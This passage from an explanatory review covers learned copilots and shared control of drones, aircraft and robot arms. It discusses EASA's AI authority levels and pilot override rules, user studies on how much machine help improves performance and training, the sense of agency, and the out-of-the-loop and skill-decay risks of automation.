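Yi proposes dividing authority by decision instead. Regulators and operators would specify which decisions the machine may make alone, which need a human's confirmation, and which it may make in an emergency for people to review afterwards. This works for choosing a new route in a storm, but it is less suited to stick commands, which arrive many times a second, too fast for a human to confirm.

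### What regulators say about machine learning

Europe's aviation regulator is writing rules that sort AI systems by how much authority they have. EASA (2026), a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, describes four levels. At Level 0, AI only processes information, and at Level 1 it assists people who make the decisions. At Level 2 it makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight. At Level 3 it may operate with little or no human intervention in real time.

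The paper says a workable human role must include override and recovery, along with training, responsibility and alerts. It warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations. That question applies directly to a pilot expected to catch a network's mistakes near the ground. The paper sets no force threshold or maximum time for a handover.

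More detailed guidance is still in draft. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released for comment a proposed third issue of its AI concept paper. It adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems, in which the human may be remote or absent. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post summarising the draft's opening chapters, a human can override a Level 2 system at any moment, while a Level 3 system has full authority to decide and act. On that reading, a learned safety filter that the pilot cannot override seems to belong at Level 3, even if it acts for only a few seconds a year.

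The concept paper is not binding. EASA took the first step towards binding rules in November 2025, when it published a proposal in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, and only supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning to follow later. Supervised learning includes imitation of expert examples, so a controller trained that way might be covered. Most of the learned flight controllers and copilots described so far used reinforcement learning, so the proposal would not yet cover them.

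As of June 2026, the text of the US transport rule does not distinguish between programmed autopilots and trained ones. Both would need the disconnect buttons, the warnings and a safe response to a pilot's force on the controls. The safe response is the hardest of these to demonstrate for a trained autopilot. Engineers can work out how a conventional autopilot's trim will respond to 20 pounds of steady pressure, but they would have to test a trained autopilot's response across many flight conditions. The FAA can also add special conditions for novel features, as it did for the A350's sidesticks and overspeed protection.

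These rules apply to civil aircraft. The fighters that have flown with learned controllers come under military authorities, which can accept different risks and can give a test pilot a switch that turns the network off.

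## Who benefits from a learned copilot, and what does it do to the pilot?

How well a pilot flies after switching off a copilot depends partly on what the pilot learned or forgot while using it. Most of the evidence, including the Lunar Lander and Air-Guardian studies, comes from beginners, who have the most to gain from a copilot.

### A copilot for landing and inspecting

Backman, Kulić and Chung (2023), in *From Novice to Skilled*, tested a learned copilot with 29 people flying a real drone. The copilot received the pilot's stick inputs and images of the ground from two cameras, but no information about which of nine platforms the pilot wanted or whether the pilot meant to land there or photograph it. Software averaged the copilot's velocity and turn-rate commands with the pilot's, so λ was always 0.5. The amount of help still varied with the gap between the two sets of commands. This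 gap was small during the approach, when the goal was unclear, and grew near the platform.

The copilot trained entirely in simulation, with simulated pilots who held a rough guess $\hat G$ of where their goal $G$ was. After each step the guess changed:

$$\hat G_{\text{next}} = \hat G + c\,\frac{u_{\text{copilot}} - u_{\text{pilot}}}{K_c} + d\,\frac{G - \hat G}{K_d}$$

$c$ sets how readily the pilot goes along with the copilot, $d$ sets how well the pilot judges depth, and $K_c$ and $K_d$ are scaling constants. Two more settings control how fast and how far the pilot moves the sticks. The term with $c$ matters because it lets the simulated pilot react to being helped, which the methods of Javdani and colleagues and Sha and colleagues did not allow for.

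Participants stood 11 metres from the centre of the arena, a distance at which depth is hard to judge. A landing counted if the drone stopped on the correct half-metre platform with its heading within 20 degrees of the target. An inspection counted if the photograph showed all four corners and the heading met the same limit. Everyone flew six missions with only the copilot's help, six with red and green lights added, and six wearing a headset that drew a line from the drone to the floor. Ten participants returned the following week to fly without help.

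| | No copilot | Copilot | Copilot and lights | Copilot and headset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful landings | 16.67% | 95.98% | 96.55% | 94.25% |
| Landing position error | 0.48 m | 0.08 m | 0.08 m | 0.08 m |
| Landing heading error | 36° | 6° | 5° | 6° |
| Successful inspections | 54.29% | 96.55% | 96.06% | 96.06% |
| Inspection time per metre of initial distance | 11.4 s | 11.1 s | 8.9 s | 12.1 s |

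Success averaged 95.59% for landing and 96.22% for inspection across the three assisted versions. The unassisted flights always came last, when people had the most practice, so the copilot's advantage can't be due to practice.

The copilot had also learned when to show the lights. In training, a simulated pilot eased off the stick on seeing red, and took the photograph or began to descend on seeing green. The copilot finished tasks sooner if it showed green at the right moment. Participants soon worked out what the lights meant without being told. The lights cut inspection time by 19.53% and distance flown by 17.86%, but did not significantly change success rates or speed up landings. Participants ranked the version with lights first and said they better understood what the copilot was signaling them to do.

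Some participants also waited for a green light when they would otherwise have tried to land. On one mission with a short approach, the copilot had too little information about the pilot's intent to show green promptly, so they hovered over the platform until it did.

### Novices and experienced pilots

With the copilot on, a participant's skill had no significant effect on success or accuracy. More skilled pilots still flew faster and more directly, and the copilot changed their commands less. Backman and colleagues conclude that novices performed about as well as experienced pilots. That is true of the success rate, but nearly everyone succeeded, so it could not have varied much with skill. Only three of the 29 participants had more than 20 hours of experience with real drones, and 20 had five hours or less.

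In the team's previous study, *Reinforcement Learning for Shared Autonomy Drone Landings* (2022), 28 participants flew a drone whose heading was locked. Landing success rose from 51.4% to 98.2% with the copilot, and again did not depend on skill. In the later study, participants also controlled the heading, which made the task much harder because many lost track of which way the drone was facing. They triggered the arena's automatic safety system 119 times during the assisted flights, compared with once in the earlier study. The copilot could do little about this, because people usually got lost before it could tell where they were going.

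Trained aircrew have different problems from beginners flying a drone. A pilot in a cockpit faces the same way as the aircraft and doesn't have to judge its height from 11 metres away. The drone could hover while its pilot thought, and indoors 14 motion-capture cameras tracked its position. None of the missions resembled a formation rejoin, a stall or air combat. The results show that a copilot can help a beginner with fine alignment. An experienced pilot already has that skill, so the same copilot might help very little or interfere.

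The first author, the closest the study came to an expert pilot, flew 20 outdoor missions with the copilot and 20 without. Landing success was 80% with the copilot and 45% without it, and inspection success was 85% with it and 62.5% without. Poor position estimates made the drone drift, which hurt both the pilot's and the copilot's performance. The results suggest that knowing the system well doesn't remove the benefit, but they come from one person, who helped design the copilot.

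### Giving less help to better pilots

Some systems adapt to the pilot's skill without measuring it. For example, a filter that blocks only bad commands intervenes less when the pilot is good. In *Task-Based Hybrid Shared Control for Training Through Forceful Interaction* (2019), the controller intervened less often for people who had performed better without help, though the correlation was only moderate.

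A pilot may hover well but descend badly, and a single skill score hides this. Lin, Byeon and Hwang (2026), in *Multidimensional Skill Training for Human Users via Shared Control*, score each manoeuvre separately:

1. Software divides expert drone flights into manoeuvres such as hovering, turning and stopping slowly.
2. A network identifies the pilot's current manoeuvre from the last three seconds of flight.
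3. A second network scores from 0 to 1 how closely the pilot's control resembles an expert's in that manoeuvre.
4. A score of up to 0.3 sets λ to 0.9, a score of up to 0.7 sets it to 0.5, and anything higher leaves the pilot in full control.

They use three fixed levels because earlier work found that continuously changing authority confuses people. The table gives the average tracking error, with the average λ in brackets.

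| Manoeuvre | No help | One overall score | Separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hover | 1.72 | 1.53 (0.40) | 0.98 (0.40) |
| Turn | 1.84 | 1.01 (0.56) | 0.71 (0.76) |
| Straight movement | 1.70 | 0.51 (0.39) | 0.43 (0.56) |
| Climb or descent | 3.11 | 3.12 (0.48) | 1.92 (0.67) |
| Slow stop | 2.59 | 1.47 (0.31) | 1.12 (0.49) |

Separate scores cut the error by 38% to 75% compared with no help. They also gave the machine a larger share of control than a single score did in every manoeuvre except hovering, so part of their advantage may come from more help rather than better-aimed help. Hovering is the fairest comparison, but its results varied widely between runs.

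All the pilots were simulated, with random noise and delay standing in for lack of skill, so the experiment can't show whether anyone learns this way. On the easiest course, the scoring network failed to distinguish experts from novices and scored everyone at about 0.5. Under the rule above, an expert would therefore give up about half the control on a course where no help is needed.

### Teaching with a copilot

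A copilot meant to train pilots should improve how they fly after its help stops, but the help itself can hinder that. Byeon, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic-Skill-Level-Based Shared Control for Human Training in Urban Air Mobility Scenario*, cite earlier work in which a fixed amount of force guidance slowed learning, possibly because people learned to control the assisted system instead of the real one.

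Their own system helps only when a novice is about to fly worse than an expert would. It predicts the next two seconds of flight and measures the distance from the experts' average path in units of the experts' own spread. On one axis, this is

$$D = \frac{|x - \mu|}{\sigma}$$

where $x$ is the novice's position, μ the experts' average and σ their standard deviation. Three metres off course in open air, where experts also vary by 3 metres, gives a $D$ of 1. The same 3 metres beside a building, where experts vary by only half a metre, gives 6. If the novice will probably exceed the experts' worst distance, λ rises to 0.5 or 0.9, and the hand controller vibrates.

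Forty novices flew a simulated air taxi between two buildings ten times alone, ten times in training, and five more times alone. During training, 10 had no help, 15 used the skill-based system, and 15 used a simpler system that discarded any command pointing too far from the machine's without replacing it. Some people in that last group took the vibration as punishment and learned the wrong task, searching for inputs that would stop it.

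All three groups followed the experts' path more closely at the end than at the start. The group with the skill-based system appeared to improve the most, but the groups did not differ significantly in how much they improved. In the last part of the route, where the pilot has to slow down for landing, Byeon and colleagues did find significantly faster learning than with unaided practice. However, they based this result on learning curves fitted to all 25 flights, including the ten with help.

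Srivastava, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching*, found clearer gains in a car-racing simulator. Their system first gives the machine an 80% share of all the controls and measures which skill improves most, on the idea that a learner is ready to practise a skill that improves with help. The driver then gets full control of the steering, the brake or the throttle, while the machine keeps its 80% share of the other two. The system's choice of what to practise matched a professional coach's in over 90% of cases.

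After five minutes of this training, drivers' unassisted lap times had improved by 29 seconds, compared with 11 seconds after five minutes of practice alone. They also left their lane or the track less often. Their lap completion rate rose more too, but the difference was not statistically significant. One driver struggled during the coached practice and felt no improvement at the time, but noticed better steering afterwards. People's own reports of whether a copilot is helping them learn may therefore be wrong.

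Both studies tested people within the same session, in Byeon's case after a five-minute break, so neither shows whether the skill lasts until the next day. *Operation and Imitation under Safety-Aware Shared Control* (2019) reports that the benefit of practicing with a safety system carried over when the system was off. But it compares people who flew alone first with people who flew alone after flying with the system, and the second group had had more practice.

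In Backman and colleagues' study, ten people returned a week after each had attempted 18 landings with the copilot, and half of them could not land successfully even once without it. Nobody had measured their unassisted landings beforehand, so they may have learned something, but they had not learned enough to land reliably.

### Control at the cost of performance

People don't always choose the level of help that gives the best results. In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2017) let 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, adjust how much a robot arm helped them. All 17 settled on a level, but some kept more control than was best for their performance. In *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application* (2024), users with limited arm mobility rated their preferred level of automation from 0 to 10. The most common answer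 was 5, and nobody chose the highest levels, because the users valued independence from technical devices.

The sense of agency is the feeling that one's own actions cause what happens. Psychologists measure what people conclude about their control with questionnaires, which ask how far they agree with statements such as "I felt as if I was causing the movement I saw." A timing test is meant to capture the feeling itself. It uses an effect called intentional binding, in which people who cause a result themselves judge the delay between their action and the result to be shorter than it really was.

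In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) gave the questionnaire to 24 people who steered a robot arm towards a can. As λ rose from 0 to 1, the arm took shorter paths and people felt less in control. The team suggests that a system could estimate this loss as it happens from the angle between the person's command and the one the robot carries out. If the machine's command is the same size as the person's and at right angles to it, the angle is 18 degrees at λ = 0.25, 45 at λ = 0.5 and 72 at λ = 0.75. If the two commands point the same way, the angle is zero at any λ.

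That would explain why drivers felt more in control with the human-centred racing filter, which made smaller corrections, than with the last-resort one.

Collier and colleagues also let people set λ themselves with a dial. The average setting was close to 0.5 in just over half of the 192 attempts, but the dial started at 0.5, and in two-thirds of attempts people didn't touch it during the task. The averages are therefore better evidence that people rarely adjust a setting while steering than that they prefer a λ near 0.5.

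Some evidence points the other way. Collier and colleagues cite four studies in which more automation raised the sense of agency. Schaff and Walter compared their copilot with a dummy that did nothing, and the 16 people flying the simulated drone rated the copilot more helpful and trustworthy, even though it often overrode them. When Zhou and colleagues asked people to rank the ways of steering a real robot arm, nobody ranked unassisted control first. The override rule received the most first places, six of 13.

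The drone studies suggest a way to reconcile these results. Participants disliked a copilot that decided to land for them, even when the landing succeeded, but were happy for it to line up the drone with the platform. They wanted to decide what to do and when, and cared less about making every small correction. Fighter pilots may want to make more of the small corrections themselves, since in close manoeuvring these are often how a pilot decides what to do.

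### Losing track and losing practice

A pilot who makes fewer corrections also has less reason to watch what is happening. Endsley and Kiris showed the danger in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). People made navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that applies written rules, at several levels of automation. When the program failed, those who had been relying on it took longer to decide for themselves and understood the situation less well. The loss was smaller when people had kept some part in the decisions. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss mainly to people passively watching the situation instead of actively working it out.

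Schutte and colleagues found the same pattern in simulator tests. Pilots took an average of about 117 seconds to notice a failure under full automation, compared with about 26 seconds when using the haptic system that made them fly the turns.

The loss of skill from lack of practice is slower and harder to see. Suppose a copilot removes 90% of a pilot's error, so that a pilot who would stray 10 metres from the path strays only 1. Over a year of assisted flying, the pilot's unassisted error doubles to 20 metres. The aircraft now strays 2 metres, which nobody is likely to notice, but if the copilot fails, it will stray 20. A record of the copilot's corrections would reveal the decline, because they would have doubled from 9 metres to 18.

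Srivastava and colleagues call this gradual loss of skill a significant concern with shared control. Their experiment was too short to measure it, but one driver found it hard to learn anything while the machine had an 80% share of every control.

Low workload is a hazard if the pilot stops following the flight. If the copilot then fails, the pilot must notice, work out what the aircraft is doing and start flying by hand within seconds, perhaps after hours of doing very little. A better copilot fails less often, so the pilot is less likely to expect a failure. People in Zhou and colleagues' study coped with a policy that nearly always failed without human help, but a policy that unreliable keeps people alert.

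Low workload doesn't always have this effect. Pilots noticed failures sooner with Schutte and colleagues' haptic system, which still took less mental effort than flying by hand. Novices who trained with Byeon and colleagues' skill-based system reported less workload during training than the other two groups, and there is no sign that they flew worse afterwards. In Zhou and colleagues' real-arm tests, workload fell under all three sharing rules while people still steered more than 40% of the time.

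Too much work is dangerous as well, as it was for the Lion Air captain who had to keep countering MCAS.
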